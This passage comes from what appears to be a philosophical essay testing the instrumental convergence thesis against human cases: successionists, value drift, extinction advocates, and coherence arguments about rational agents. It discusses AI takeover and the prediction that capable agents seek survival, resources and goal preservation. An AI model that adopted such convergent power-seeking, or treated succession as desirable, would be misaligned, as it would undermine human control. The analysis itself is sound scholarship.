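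Whether the mathematician should welcome replacement depends on how likely her AI successors are to care about mathematics. Suppose she thinks humans have a 0.3 chance of ever proving her conjecture, successors who cared about mathematics would have a 0.9 chance, and successors who didn't care would never try. If *s* is the probability that they would care, stepping aside gives the conjecture a 0.9*s* chance of being proved. She should therefore welcome them if *s* is more than a third. Soares would say that *s* is tiny unless we learn to give AI systems particular values.

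Even if she is more hopeful than he is, she has a reason to wait. Suppose *s* is 0.5. Handing over at once gives her 0.45, which is better than 0.3. But if she could first find out what the successors want, she could hand over to those who care about mathematics and keep humans in charge otherwise. This option is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Waiting might have drawbacks, and the test might be unreliable, so the gain could be smaller in practice. To wait, she needs humans to stay alive and in control, so survival and power are useful to a careful successionist until she hands over.

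### Why the view might spread

Kulveit thinks that successionism is false and dangerous, but his essay is mostly about why people might come to believe it whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI systems know the arguments that they could be disastrous, but also want to think of themselves as good. They find the thought of becoming obsolete sad and extinction worse, yet people have learned from two centuries of experience that new technology usually makes life better. These beliefs and feelings are uncomfortable to hold together. Someone who decides that AI systems are humanity's rightful heirs can stop worrying and regard his job as heroic.

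He argues that people build the view from ideas already in circulation. They may have learned to despise humanity for its treatment of animals and the environment. They have also learned, rightly, to admire those who fought against racism, so the charge of "speciesism" stings. They complete the view with the idea that history has a direction.

Kulveit's explanation is plausible, but he gives no data for it. He does make a testable claim, that the discomfort should be greatest among people close to the development of advanced AI and should grow as such systems get nearer. If successionism were just as common among people who work far from AI, that would be evidence against his explanation. It also fits some successionists better than others. When Moravec published *Mind Children*, machines that could replace humanity were a distant prospect, so he had much less to feel guilty about than someone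 at a leading AI company has now.

The cause of a belief matters less to instrumental convergence than it may seem. A man might become a Quaker because he fell in love with one and still be a sincere pacifist twenty years later. If an AI engineer adopts successionism for comfort and then comes to value the machines' future above our own, he has an unusual final goal. If he only professes it for comfort, he may still want his children to inherit the world. In that case he is failing to act on his own goals, which is instrumentally irrational. Perhaps the easiest way to tell is to see whether he would still hold the view after leaving the industry.

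Another of Kulveit's objections bears on the factual dispute. He thinks successionists often defend the claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then act as if they had shown that the form we are likely to get will be good. The mathematician would make this mistake if she concluded that machines who loved proofs would deserve the world, then gave it to the first machines available without checking whether they loved proofs.

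### Attachment to one's own kind

Nina Panickssery, another AI researcher, would object to successionism even if the successors were as good as Shiller hopes. In *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), she bases her objection on a preference for her own kind, not on a claim that biological humans have special moral value. She compares this to preferring her family to strangers with similar qualities, and says she wouldn't let anyone sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for kinder, cleverer and happier people. She can accept very gradual change in what humans are, as long as each generation comes from the last and endorses the next.

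Shiller anticipates an objection of this sort. He calls the attachment understandable, but compares it to bias in favour of one's own sex or race, and thinks we should set it aside when we judge the argument. This is a fair reply to someone who says that human lives are worth more because they are human. It is less effective against Panickssery, who is telling us what she wants. A father who pays for his daughter's piano lessons doesn't believe that she objectively matters more than other children. If Shiller is right, the father might have a moral reason to spend the money on somebody else's child, but he hasn't made a mistake about how to get what he wants.

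Panickssery's preference also means that continuity of goals cannot fully replace survival for her. Even if successors shared all her opinions and pursued every project she cares about, she would still have lost something, because one of her final goals is about particular people and their descendants. Sutton treats this attachment as more flexible. He told Patel that we can choose whether to see AI systems as our offspring and be proud of them, or as something alien and be horrified, though he found it puzzling that such a strong feeling could be a choice.

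### What successionists would give up

Welcoming replacement by AI requires very little indifference to one's own survival. In Shiller's proposal, nobody dies early, and the last humans live in comfort with each other and their artificial descendants for company. Similarly, a couple who decide not to have children don't shorten their own lives. Someone who welcomes replacement can consistently protect her own life, for example by wearing a seat belt and taking her blood pressure tablets.

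Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to preserve itself, but humanity isn't an agent with a single set of goals, as Sutton notes in the first step of his argument. So people's willingness to let the species end reflects what they want for the future, and doesn't show that they have no use for their own lives. Someone who welcomed a succession in which the machines killed her would be giving up her own life, but she would be doing so for a goal, like the people who said they would jump in front of a trolley to save five others.

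People's reasons for accepting replacement matter more for goal-content integrity. People who welcome successors because they will carry on the same goals are good evidence for the thesis. They care more that the goals are pursued than about who pursues them, which is what Bostrom expects of software that can copy itself. Shiller's impartial person also keeps her goal. Her successors don't have to share it, because a happy creature adds to the world's happiness even if it never thinks about anyone else's. But somebody has to keep caring about happiness, because Shiller wants all later generations to have good lives too, and creatures with no interest in happiness might design miserable successors.

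Sutton is the real exception to the prediction that a brilliant person will guard his present goals against change. Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022) quotes him as saying that creating or becoming more intelligent beings will change "the goals we set for ourselves and our societies", and he recommends it. Like the prospective parent, he expects values to change and isn't trying to prevent that.

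It isn't clear how far Sutton's tolerance goes. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that if we expected the next generation to be Nazis, kinship wouldn't make us comfortable about handing them power. Sutton didn't say whether he would accept even them, and replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls the atom bombs.

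## People who accept the end of human values

Sutton never said how bad his successors' values could become before he would object. Some people seem to accept even the worst case, a future without the things humans value, such as friendship and music, and without anything that cares about them.

People who accept the end of human values are the hardest human case for goal-content integrity. The parent at the flooded cellar gives up her life, but the child she wanted to save may survive. Someone who expects AI successors to carry on her values loses little that she cares about, if she is right. But a person who accepts the end of human values expects that nothing will eventually be left of her own, and she doesn't object, although Bostrom's argument implies that she should.

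Some people who accept the end of human values expect our descendants to drift away from those values and think we should let that happen. Others want humanity to die out and leave no successor.

### Hanson's argument that our values won't last anyway

Robin Hanson argued in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) that "our default future was never going to be aligned", meaning that our descendants would not have shared our values even without AI. He assumes that human culture is very flexible, that it has changed greatly over the last 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the old speed, a change in values that used to take three hundred years would take six, so people alive today might meet descendants who want very different things and are more powerful than they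 are.

Hanson thinks this is close to what people fear from AI, namely a machine that suddenly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. One of his readers replied that "all humans die" seems an important difference between the two futures. Forethought uses a similar argument in a newsletter to defend handing the future to AI systems. Values will shift enormously over long periods anyway, so AI values that were strange to us would be no special drawback. But this shows at most that the alternative is just as bad, which is no reason to be content with handing over the future.

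In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by our values if they had time to reflect on them. But he grants for the sake of argument that, even without AI, future humans would create a world that was worthless from our point of view. In that case, he says, anyone who cares about the future having value needs to exert more control over it. Hanson's forecast would then be a reason to guard our values.

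Hanson answers by asking whether we aren't glad that the Greeks failed to make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad to have been created instead of someone with other values, even creatures who want as much suffering as possible. He thinks we should ask whether the Greeks would be glad, after reflection, that they didn't control us. If we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't rely on the Greeks being persuaded, because he thinks competition and accident have changed human values far more than good reasons have. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, an online response to him, similarly points out that earlier humans didn't endorse the drift that followed them.

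Carlsmith is still uneasy about controlling what later people will want. The next essay in the series takes the wish for control to its extreme. If even a slight difference in values would ruin the future once a very powerful agent acted on it, I should distrust my neighbours and also my own later self, who might read a book or fall in love and come to value different things. Only my present self would be fit to rule. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion, and almost nobody guards their values so closely. But people can reject it and still mind if everything we value disappears.

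### Four ways of not minding

Suppose four members of a village choir hear a lecture about Hanson's forecast and come away believing that in three hundred years nothing will sing or care about anything else they love. None of them objects, but their reasons differ.

Anna wants her friends and family to have good lives, but she cares half as much about each generation as about the one before it. The tenth generation after hers and all later ones together receive about a tenth of one percent of her concern, so she has almost no reason to protect her values for their sake. But if Hanson is right about the pace of change, those values could be lost while her children are alive, and then she should mind a great deal.

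Some people care about the future more than Anna does. In *Future Generations*, a conversation with Hanson on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Agnes Callard says that the thought of no more generations fills her with a kind of panic.

Another singer, Bela, does care about the distant future, but he most wants the minds living then to follow their own judgement. If they give up singing because they prefer something else, he has got what he wanted. He would object to a tyrant who prevented all later minds from thinking for themselves, even if the tyrant loved choral music. His final goal is about other people's goals, and he has as much reason to protect it as anyone has to protect a simpler one.

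Hanson often sounds like Bela. He argues in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that we should free our artificial descendants to choose what they become. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he says that forcing such minds to stay close to our present culture looks a lot like slavery. But he expects them to inherit laughter, love, law and much else from us, so he isn't predicting a complete loss of human values.

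But he doesn't welcome every change, and in the same essay he complains that the world's dominant culture is drifting into dysfunction. Hanson expects world population to start falling within decades, and insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, to replace that culture within a few centuries. One remedy he likes is to tie "futarchy", his proposal to choose policies with the help of betting markets, to "a sacred long-term goal". A government that kept such a goal for centuries would be practising goal-content integrity.

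In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?* Hanson considers a more radical view, on which nearly all his values are guesses about how to win at natural selection and he should drop any that stop working. That would make them instrumental goals, which Bostrom's argument gives nobody a reason to preserve. To test this view, a reader asked whether Hanson would rather have mindless, mouse-like descendants that friendly aliens carried all over the galaxy, or a much smaller number of intelligent descendants who never left Earth. The mouse-like descendants would be winning at natural selection, so if he would still choose the intelligent ones, he has at least one final goal besides winning at it.

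Carmen, unlike Bela, very much wants singing to continue, but she thinks nothing she does could make a difference. Suppose the survival of singing has a value of 1,000 to her, and the effort of a campaign to protect it has a value of −5. She should campaign only if doing so would raise the probability that singing survives by more than 0.005, and she thinks the improvement would be almost zero. If someone showed her an easy method that worked, she would use it.

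Many people who seem to accept drift may not believe it will happen. Hanson, who has talked to audiences about the future for four decades, says most are vaguely optimistic until someone describes it in plausible detail. Then they become deeply uncomfortable, and usually recover by deciding that it's only science fiction. He thinks people would probably have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. These are one man's impressions, but if he is right, people guard their values much more readily when they can see the threat, as we would expect if instrumental convergence holds.

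The last singer, Dov, says that kindness matters wherever and whenever anyone lives. Someone offers him a button that would keep kindness alive in at least some future minds, without forcing anything on anyone. He believes it would work, and he would give up nothing by pressing it. He shrugs and goes home without pressing it.

Dov is the only one of the four who counts against the thesis, and he counts only against the prediction. Pressing the button would have given him more of what he says he wants, but he didn't press it.

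Such people would be hard to identify. A defender of the thesis could say that Dov is like Anna and cares about kindness only in his own time. To rule this out, we would need evidence that he cares about the far future, and the most obvious evidence would be that he tries to protect what he values there. A less direct sign could be a donation to a campaign to keep nuclear waste from hurting people ten thousand years from now. Dov would then clearly care about people that distant, and his shrug would be much harder to explain.

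### People who want humanity to end

In *Better Never to Have Been*, the philosopher David Benatar (2006) argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, and that it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls him probably the most influential contemporary proponent of anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children.

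Benatar's main argument compares a person's existence with her never existing. If she exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good. If she never exists, the absence of her pain is good, even though nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of her pleasure isn't bad, because nobody is there to miss it. Suppose her life would contain *a* units of pleasure and *b* units of pain. Most people would say her life is worth starting if *a* is sufficiently larger than *b*. On Benatar's view, never existing spares her *b* and deprives nobody of *a*, so never existing is better whenever *b* is above zero, however large *a* is. He supports the asymmetry by noting that we feel sad for people who suffer in distant countries, but don't mourn the happy people who might have lived in uninhabited places.

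Anti-natalists draw a very strong conclusion. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, notes that they think it holds even if the additional people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. Most critics deny that the asymmetry exists. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts the asymmetry but argues that it doesn't imply that never existing is better.

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants the same end, mainly for the sake of the rest of nature. Its home page says that if people voluntarily stop breeding, Earth's biosphere can "return to good health". In the movement's first newsletter, *These EXIT Times*, Knight (1991) predicted that wildlife would begin to recover and wilderness would expand as humans became rarer. He described phasing out humanity as "choosing a better life for all".

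Benatar and Knight see human extinction as a means, Benatar to spare people harm and Knight to let the natural world thrive. Each expects a future without people to realise his values very well, even though nobody will be left to hold them. So unlike Dov, neither is indifferent to his own values.

Benatar and Knight don't want the same future. The web page *Better Never To Have Been* describes Benatar's book of the same title as advocating the end of all sentient life. A forest full of animals that go hungry and eat each other would not meet that goal, though Knight would be very happy with it.

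### Why an extinction advocate should look after himself

Someone who wants humanity to end can still have a use for his own survival, because his death would do almost nothing to bring extinction about, whereas while alive he can persuade other people. If each year he persuades ten people to have no children, and each would otherwise have had one, then each year of his advocacy results in ten fewer births.

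| What happens to the advocate | Fewer births over the next 30 years |
|---|---|
| He dies today | 0 |
| He lives and works alone | 300 |
| He lives, and a donation triples the number of people he persuades | 900 |
| He lives, but stops caring after ten years | 100 |

The advocate's goal therefore gives him a reason to stay healthy, raise money and stay committed, as a campaign for village schools would. He differs from a person who simply wants to die, because his aim concerns everyone else at least as much as himself.

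The movement does behave a little like this. Its motto is "May we live long and die out". According to the student newspaper Daily Nexus, the movement calls suicide "a hard sell" and says that it "doesn't set an example others will follow", which is an instrumental reason to stay alive. Knight invited readers to copy and share his newsletter, and asked for volunteer translators. He seems to have found them, because by 2021 the movement's home page offered more than thirty languages.

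Benatar has also kept defending his view. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, he answers a new group of critics, having already replied to most of the earlier ones. But the final goal he has reason to guard is sparing people harm, not the conclusion that humanity should end. If Draper's argument convinced him, he could drop that conclusion and still care just as much about that goal.

An advocate of human extinction may need to stay alive even more than other campaigners do. The web page about Benatar's book raises the problem of selection pressure. People who accept the argument have no children, so other people raise the next generation. If parents pass on some of their wish for a family, each person persuaded makes the next generation harder to persuade. Advocates who follow their own argument also have no children who might continue their work, so they have to recruit other people's.

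An antinatalist also has to consider the last people alive. Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) criticises Benatar for not looking closely at who these "final people" would be or how bad their lives would get, though he acknowledges that they may suffer a great deal. They would need food and nursing when nobody younger was left to provide it. An advocate who took this seriously would have a use for enormous wealth and very good machines, and one who also wanted to be sure that no creature capable of suffering ever evolved again would need even more.

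### Means they refuse to use

Yet no extinction advocate seems to be trying to take over a government. One reason is that they don't expect to succeed. A representative of the movement told Eugene Weekly (2008) that its chances of success were "slim and none", but that it was still a good idea. He also said that about 80 percent of the reaction at the conference he was attending had been extremely positive, but agreeing in principle is easy.

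They also set moral limits on how humanity may end. Benatar wants it to end by people having no more children, and the movement's name includes the word "voluntary". Knight wrote during the 1991 Gulf War that killing is deplorable whatever the justification. Green Matters reports that the movement opposes war, famine, pandemics and murder, even though all of these reduce the human population.

Such limits can remove most of the reason to seek power. Suppose an advocate has a one in a million chance of success as an ordinary citizen. If he ruled the world and was willing to use force, the chance might be one in a hundred. If he ruled the world but would only persuade people, it might be two in a million. Ruling would raise his chance by about 0.01 if he would use force but by only 0.000001 if he would not, so an advocate who refuses to use force has almost no reason to seek power for this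 goal. An observer who predicted that he would seek power to help end humanity would be wrong.

Power would still make extinction much more likely, so the usefulness claim is unaffected. The advocate may know this. He refuses because he thinks coercion is wrong, not because he thinks it wouldn't work. Thorstad refuses to rob a bank for the same sort of reason.

Some of these limits could be strategic, since a movement that says suicide is a hard sell might only be worried about its image. A strategic limit would last only while the movement was weak, because a member who gained control of a government might decide he no longer needed to persuade anyone. Knight's statement that killing is deplorable regardless of justifications sounds like a moral limit, which would hold even then, but he has never had the power that would test it.

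In 1958 R. N. Smart pointed out that if our only duty were to reduce suffering, a ruler with a weapon that could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly ought to use it. Someone who cared only about preventing harm would have a strong reason to do so, because it would prevent all the harm that later generations would suffer. Advocates of extinction who refused to use the weapon would therefore show that they cared about something besides the result, such as people's right to decide for themselves.

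Carlsmith similarly thinks that good agents need enough power to protect what is good, but don't have to become dictators or seek power the way a paperclip maximiser would. An extinction advocate with similar scruples could turn down an army and still accept an hour on national radio.

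## The reply that humans are not fully rational

The extinction advocate who turns down an army seems to know what he is doing, and so do many other people who give up survival, wealth or control over the future. A defender of instrumental convergence could explain these cases one at a time, but a single reply might deal with them all. The reply is that the thesis is about fully rational agents and humans are not fully rational, so human choices cannot refute it.

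"Not fully rational" can mean several things, though. It can mean that a person overlooks a good way of getting what she wants, or sees it but fails to act on it. It can mean that her behaviour comes from many evolved drives, such as hunger, jealousy and love for her children, with no final goal underlying them all. Or it can mean that her preferences contradict one another, as when she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. Each failing would rule out different people as counterexamples, so a defender of instrumental convergence who relies on one needs evidence for that one.

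### Overlooking one's own reasons

Bostrom expects convergent goals to predict an agent's behaviour better the more intelligent it is, since an intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. So we should expect ordinary people to miss some of their reasons, and they do. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. After the change, 86 percent took part, compared with 49 percent of similar employees hired earlier, who had to sign up. Much of the gap probably comes from people who wanted a pension but hadn't filled in the form. But many of the new members left their contributions at the rate the company had picked, so inertia may also have kept some of them in the plan.

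Results like this give the defender a good explanation of why people save less than their own goals require. They don't explain why a woman turns down chemotherapy after three conversations with her oncologist, because she hasn't overlooked the usefulness of being alive. Washington hadn't overlooked the power of the presidency either. When someone has plainly considered a convergent goal and set it aside, the defender has to find some other fault in their reasoning.

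### People without a single final goal

In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), the mathematician Olle Häggström discusses four challenges to Omohundro and Bostrom's theory. One is what he calls the "messy case of human motivations". The others are self-referential goals that lead to contradictions, a puzzle about physics from Max Tegmark, and the possibility that there are objective moral truths. He finds all four "far from conclusive", but thinks they call for some caution about predictions that rest on the theory.

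Human motives might be hard to sort into final and instrumental goals. A man works late to get a promotion, which he wants in order to impress his father. If he still wants the promotion after his father dies, an instrumental goal seems to have become a final one, or perhaps the two were never separate. If he also eats when he is hungry and loses his temper when a colleague insults him, there may be no list of final goals from which anyone could work out what he has instrumental reason to do.

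The usefulness claim doesn't need such a list. Money will buy the man dinner and also pay for a lawyer if he hits the colleague. Something that serves most of his drives is useful to him even if the drives have no common purpose. The prediction also requires him to set aside the drive of the moment and gather what will serve all of them later. Armstrong and colleagues point out that general statements about agents that maximise a utility function are true only if the agents have fairly simple goals, and human morality is probably very complicated.

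A defender can therefore say that people are too irrational for the prediction to apply to them. But that would rule out using people as evidence for the prediction as well as against it. Omohundro could no longer cite the self-improvement industry as support, since its customers are as irrational as everyone else.

### What coherent preferences are

Economists have a more exact idea of what makes preferences rational. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out a standard version with four axioms:

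- Completeness. Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity. If it likes a week in Rome at least as much as a week in Paris, and Paris at least as much as Oslo, then it likes Rome at least as much as Oslo.
- Independence. If it prefers Rome to Paris, it also prefers a coin toss between Rome and staying at home to a coin toss between Paris and staying at home.
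- Continuity. If it likes Rome best and Oslo least, it would give up a certain week in Paris for a gamble with a high enough chance of Rome, but not for one with a high enough chance of Oslo.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The agent doesn't have to calculate this, as long as its choices match the result. Suppose Rome is worth 10 to the agent, Paris 7 and Oslo 0. A gamble with a 0.8 chance of Rome and a 0.2 chance of Oslo is worth 8, so the agent prefers it to Paris. If the chance of Rome drops to 0.6, the gamble is worth 6 and the agent prefers Paris.

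A person whose preferences break the axioms can lose money and gain nothing. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007) gives the example of someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Each time he arrives, he wants to leave for the next city. If each drive costs him $5 in petrol, a round trip costs $15 and puts him back where he began, and he can repeat it until he runs out of money. Philosophers call this a money pump, because a trader who knew about the loop could charge him for every step.

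### Omohundro's self-improving machines

Omohundro uses the money pump to argue that machines would come to resemble the rational agent of economics more than people do. He grants that this agent is "not a very good model for human behavior", but argues that a system that can examine and rewrite itself would notice the loop in its preferences, see that it was wasting fuel, and have an incentive to remove the loop. He thinks it would also have an incentive to correct mistakes about known odds, as in roulette, and uncertain ones, as in a horse race. He claims that a system that removed every such weakness would have to behave like the rational agent of economics.

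Evolution does something similar, but only for situations that arise. Omohundro remembers a male bird that took its reflection in the bumper of his family's car for a rival, flew at it for hours, and came back every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among such bumpers, birds that ignored them would have left more offspring and the habit would have died out. He thinks human irrationality is also concentrated in situations that were rare while our species was evolving, whereas a self-improving machine would look for its weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

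If that is right, some human exceptions are much more likely to be irrational than others. Parents have always had to rescue children from floods, so the mother at the cellar door, unlike the bird, faces a kind of problem her ancestors faced too. Nobody's ancestors had to decide whether to leave the world to artificial minds or what to do with $100 billion. People's answers to such questions may be no wiser than the bird's reaction to the bumper, though that applies equally to people who choose survival and the top prize.

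### Coherent agents can want anything

The four axioms concern how an agent's preferences fit together but don't specify what it should prefer, so an agent can satisfy all of them and still want to die.

Williams's heroine is tired of living after three hundred years. Suppose she gives a utility of 1 to a natural death and 0 to three more centuries of life, and has to drink from one of two bottles. The first holds the elixir with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.8. Her expected utility is 0.9 from the first and 0.2 from the second, so she chooses the first. Her preferences are complete and transitive, no trader could exploit her through a cycle of trades, and making her more coherent would not make her want to live.

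Accepting replacement by AI can be just as coherent. The person who would hand the Earth to artificial minds on a one-in-seven chance that they were conscious was multiplying probabilities by amounts of welfare, as expected utility theory recommends. If some of the people who would hesitate want only to maximize expected total welfare, and hesitate because the conclusion feels wrong, making them more rational would turn them into successionists.

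People who let their values drift may satisfy all four axioms at any one time, even though incoherence seems a better explanation here. The violinist might sell her instrument for £4,000 when her baby arrives, because she no longer cares about the sonatas, and buy it back for £5,000 six years later, when she cares again. She would then have the same violin and £1,000 less, rather like the driver in Palo Alto. Yet she may have satisfied the axioms both when she sold it and when she bought it back. The axioms apply to her preferences at one time, and only a further requirement that she keep the same preferences would rule out her loss. That requirement is very close to goal-content integrity, so a defender who appeals to it assumes the convergent goal he wanted to explain.

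### If every exception counts as irrational

Part of the prediction is true almost by definition, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at choosing means to an end. If surviving is the best way for an agent to get what it wants, then an agent with enough of that skill will try to survive. The definition leaves open how often survival is the best way, and how many of the agents we call intelligent have that much skill.

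The second of these depends on what we mean by "intelligent". Häggström (2021) discusses an objection by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who think the usual argument for catastrophic risk from AI switches between two meanings. They say the prediction that machines will surpass us relies on general intelligence, while the claim that such machines could have any goal relies on instrumental intelligence. A defender of convergence could make the same switch when talking about people. Einstein was intelligent in the general sense. Someone who cites clever people who pursued wealth as evidence for the thesis, but dismisses Einstein because he wasn't intelligent in the instrumental sense, is choosing the meaning of "intelligent" to suit the thesis.

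*Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012) comes close to ruling out some exceptions by definition. In a passage about the many forms of irrationality, Omohundro mentions agents whose goal is to destroy themselves, change their own goals or use up their resources. He calls them "perverse" and leaves them aside because he doesn't think they matter for understanding practical technology. That may be sensible for an engineer, but none of the four axioms excludes these agents. If we call people irrational just because they have such goals, no human could ever count against the thesis.

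A critic can also do the opposite and describe everyone as rational. The driver in Palo Alto could simply like driving, or he could value being in Berkeley at noon and in Palo Alto at one. Bales shows that we can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility if we are free to choose the utilities, because we can give a high value to whatever the agent did and none to anything else. So saying that an agent maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour until we limit what the agent might want, and Bales thinks we may learn more from those limits than from the mathematics.

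Both tricks fail if we look for signs of irrationality apart from the refusal itself. A man who turns down an operation because he mistakes a 2 percent risk for a 20 percent one will probably change his mind when his doctor explains the figures. Someone who refuses in a panic may be grateful the next day that nobody accepted the refusal. Other people, including some of the patients who ask for an assisted death, show no such signs. Benatar also seems able to reason, even if he is wrong about having children.

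It is controversial whether rational people have to maximise anything. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, challenge the assumption that we can understand human rationality as maximising preference satisfaction. If they are right, a person could fail to fit the economists' model without making a mistake. The customer who hands back the extra change may be an example.

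### Whether agents are pushed towards coherence

The reply also assumes that agents more capable than us would become more coherent. Otherwise the human exceptions would be a fair sample of intelligent agents. Armstrong and colleagues give four reasons to doubt that an incoherent agent would turn itself into an expected utility maximiser.

Their first reason is that full rationality takes more computation than anyone can do. In his 2012 paper, Omohundro himself considers how much it would take to choose perfectly by the most straightforward method. With *S* possible sensations, *A* possible actions and *N* steps to plan, the computation grows in proportion to *N* × *Sᴺ* × *Aᴺ*. For ten sensations, ten actions and ten steps, that comes to about 10²¹ operations, which would take a computer doing a billion a second more than 30,000 years. Real agents have to use shortcuts, so they get only some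 of the benefits of coherence.

Becoming a maximiser is also risky. Armstrong and colleagues call such agents "totalitarian" because they sacrifice anything their utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what it includes. A vicar who listed and scored everything he values, but forgot friendship, would give up his friends for a slightly better choir if he lived strictly by the list. An agent that doesn't understand its own values very well therefore has good reason not to become a maximiser.

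Third, an agent that is exploitable in theory may lose very little in practice. People buy extended warranties they don't need, but hardly anyone pays repeatedly for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. It isn't worth a shopper's while to spend a hundred hours repairing her preferences to save £80 a year on warranties. Bostrom agrees that an agent can safely leave some of its beliefs incoherent if it doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or if it never bets as a rule.

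The last reason is that a group of agents might agree to give up some individual rationality to stay together. A family, for example, would struggle to stay together if its members recalculated every evening whether to be loyal to each other.

Other critics doubt that incoherent agents are exploitable. Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, argues that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or choose something worse than it could have had. The famous results assume the axioms and don't prove that breaking them leads to losses. He concentrates on completeness. Suppose a woman can't rank a job in Lisbon against a job in Oslo, even when Lisbon offers her an extra €1,000. She might swap Lisbon with the bonus for Oslo, then Oslo for Lisbon without the bonus, and so lose €1,000. But she can prevent such losses, without having to rank the two jobs, by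 never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down.

Bales suspects that the argument for completeness still works if all we want is to predict how agents behave. He thinks the weak point is the continuity axiom, for which nobody has produced a money pump. People with sacred values can violate this axiom. Suppose a farmer would like $10,000 but wouldn't accept any risk of losing his family's land to get it, even one in a billion. If he already had the $10,000 and the land was at risk, a trader could charge him $100 to remove a one-in-ten risk, and the same $100 to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. That may look foolish, but the farmer gets something he wants each time, so he doesn't suffer the guaranteed loss that a money pump requires.

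Bales adds that some very successful agents are exploitable. A company board that votes by majority, for instance, can have cyclic preferences. If Alice prefers plan X to Y and Y to Z, Bob prefers Y to Z and Z to X, and Carol prefers Z to X and X to Y, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies in highly competitive markets still vote this way, presumably because rivals seldom find a way to profit from the cycle. People lose far more to fraudsters and better-informed investors than to money pumps. Coherence doesn't protect against either group, so an agent might do better to learn about the stock market than to make its preferences coherent.

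Bales also reports a finding that doesn't fit well with the idea that intelligence brings coherence. According to the psychologist Keith Stanovich, many animals come at least roughly close to satisfying the axioms that people break. An animal that cares about little besides food has few preferences that could conflict, while a person can want a quiet life and a famous one in the same afternoon. (Whether AI models become more coherent as they grow larger is something researchers can measure directly.)

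Defenders of the push towards coherence answer most of these doubts by pointing to competition. They argue that rivals looking for weaknesses will soon exploit a loop in an agent's preferences, and that developers, customers and other AI systems will all favour machines that don't waste resources. Armstrong and colleagues accept that the case is strongest under competition. Their best example of people who come close to maximising expected utility is financial traders, and then only at work. Bales accepts a modest version of the argument. He thinks this kind of pressure would make advanced AI systems more coherent, especially in situations they often meet. He also mentions Yudkowsky's view that these systems might look coherent in most of their dealings with us because we wouldn't be clever enough to find the remaining gaps.

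This is a reasonable answer, but competition does more than make preferences consistent. The trading floor also removes people who don't much want money, however consistent they are. Unlike Wittgenstein, who could give away a fortune and remain a philosopher, a company that gave away its capital would soon cease to exist. The abstract of the paper about the paperclip and thumbtack machines, reproduced in Häggström (2020), *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*, suggests that machines in highly competitive surroundings might end up with nearly the same utility function, the one that works best for influencing other agents. Most survivors in such a world would pursue resources, as predicted, but partly because competition had removed agents with other goals.

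### Whether more rational people pursue convergent goals more

If human exceptions are mostly failures of rationality, they should become rarer as people become more rational. On average, more rational people should be richer, live longer and guard their values more carefully. Researchers have collected data on the first two predictions, though no study was designed to test instrumental convergence.

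The study closest to the question is *Who Is (More) Rational?* by Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014). They gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 decisions each. In each decision, the participant divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one of them, with equal chances. The exchange rate between the accounts changed between decisions. A participant contradicted herself if she chose one division when she could have afforded another, and later chose the other when she could have afforded the first with money to spare. They scored each person by how much her budgets would have to shrink to remove the contradictions. A perfect score was 1, and the average was 0.88, which corresponds to shrinking the budgets by 12%.

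People who made more consistent choices tended to be richer. A consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, even after accounting for income, education and other characteristics.

We would expect this if the reply were right, but other explanations are possible. People who grow up with money may get more practice at financial decisions. Worry about debt could make someone careless in an experiment, in which case wealth would lead to consistency rather than the reverse. Even if consistency does make people richer, it may do so by preventing mistakes, without making anyone want more.

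The score also measures only coherence. A participant who put her whole budget into the first account every time, even when the second was far cheaper, would have earned a perfect 1. She would have passed up an equally good chance of a bigger payment without violating any axiom about consistency. Choi and colleagues noticed this and constructed a second measure to detect such choices.

Zagorsky (2007), in *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, used a survey that had followed thousands of Americans since their youth. He found that each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, but he found no clear link between IQ and wealth after controlling for other factors. A defender of instrumental convergence could attribute this to poor planning, since people with high IQs can also plan badly. A critic could say that they had found better uses for the money than saving it.

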